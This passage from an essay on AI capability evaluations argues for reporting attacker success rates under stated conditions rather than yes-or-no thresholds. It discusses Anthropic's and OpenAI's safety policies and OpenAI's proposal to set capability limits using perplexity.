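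Most people will read a one-sentence summary, not a table with seven fields. The summary can leave out the conditions, as happened when news reports compared scores from different harnesses. A good summary can keep the most important ones: "In our tests, one person with $1,000 and a public account succeeded in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts." This is still one short sentence, and readers learn much more from it than from "the model poses a low risk".

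The hardest objection is that a company has to decide whether to release a model, and a list of success rates doesn't settle that decision. But a graded measure can lead to a definite rule, as it does in TLS, where the software either changes the key or doesn't. A company could likewise commit to adding safeguards once a given attacker's success rate exceeds 5%. Such a rule is hard to apply when the tests can't show whether the rate is above or below the limit. gentic.news argues that in such cases yes-or-no thresholds favour the verdict "not crossed". It also notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2, although the company judged that Mythos 5 had crossed only CB-1. A rule can remove this bias by requiring safeguards unless the developer has shown that the rate is below the limit. OpenAI did something similar when it paused work on Astra because it "cannot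 rule out" Critical capability.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently moved in different directions on this. *Section 2* of the same online notes on Anthropic's policy reports that version 3.0 put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That allows for uncertainty but makes it harder for outsiders to say the company has broken its own rule. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI favours basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, combined with other tests.

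A limit on perplexity would give a clear yes or no. Measuring perplexity requires only a fixed model and a set of texts, so a tester can't get a misleading result by choosing a weak scaffold, but for the same reason the measurement misses much of what an elicitor can add. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Crossing the limit could still oblige a company to run more expensive tests, and the decision about release could then depend on what a specified attacker achieves in those tests.
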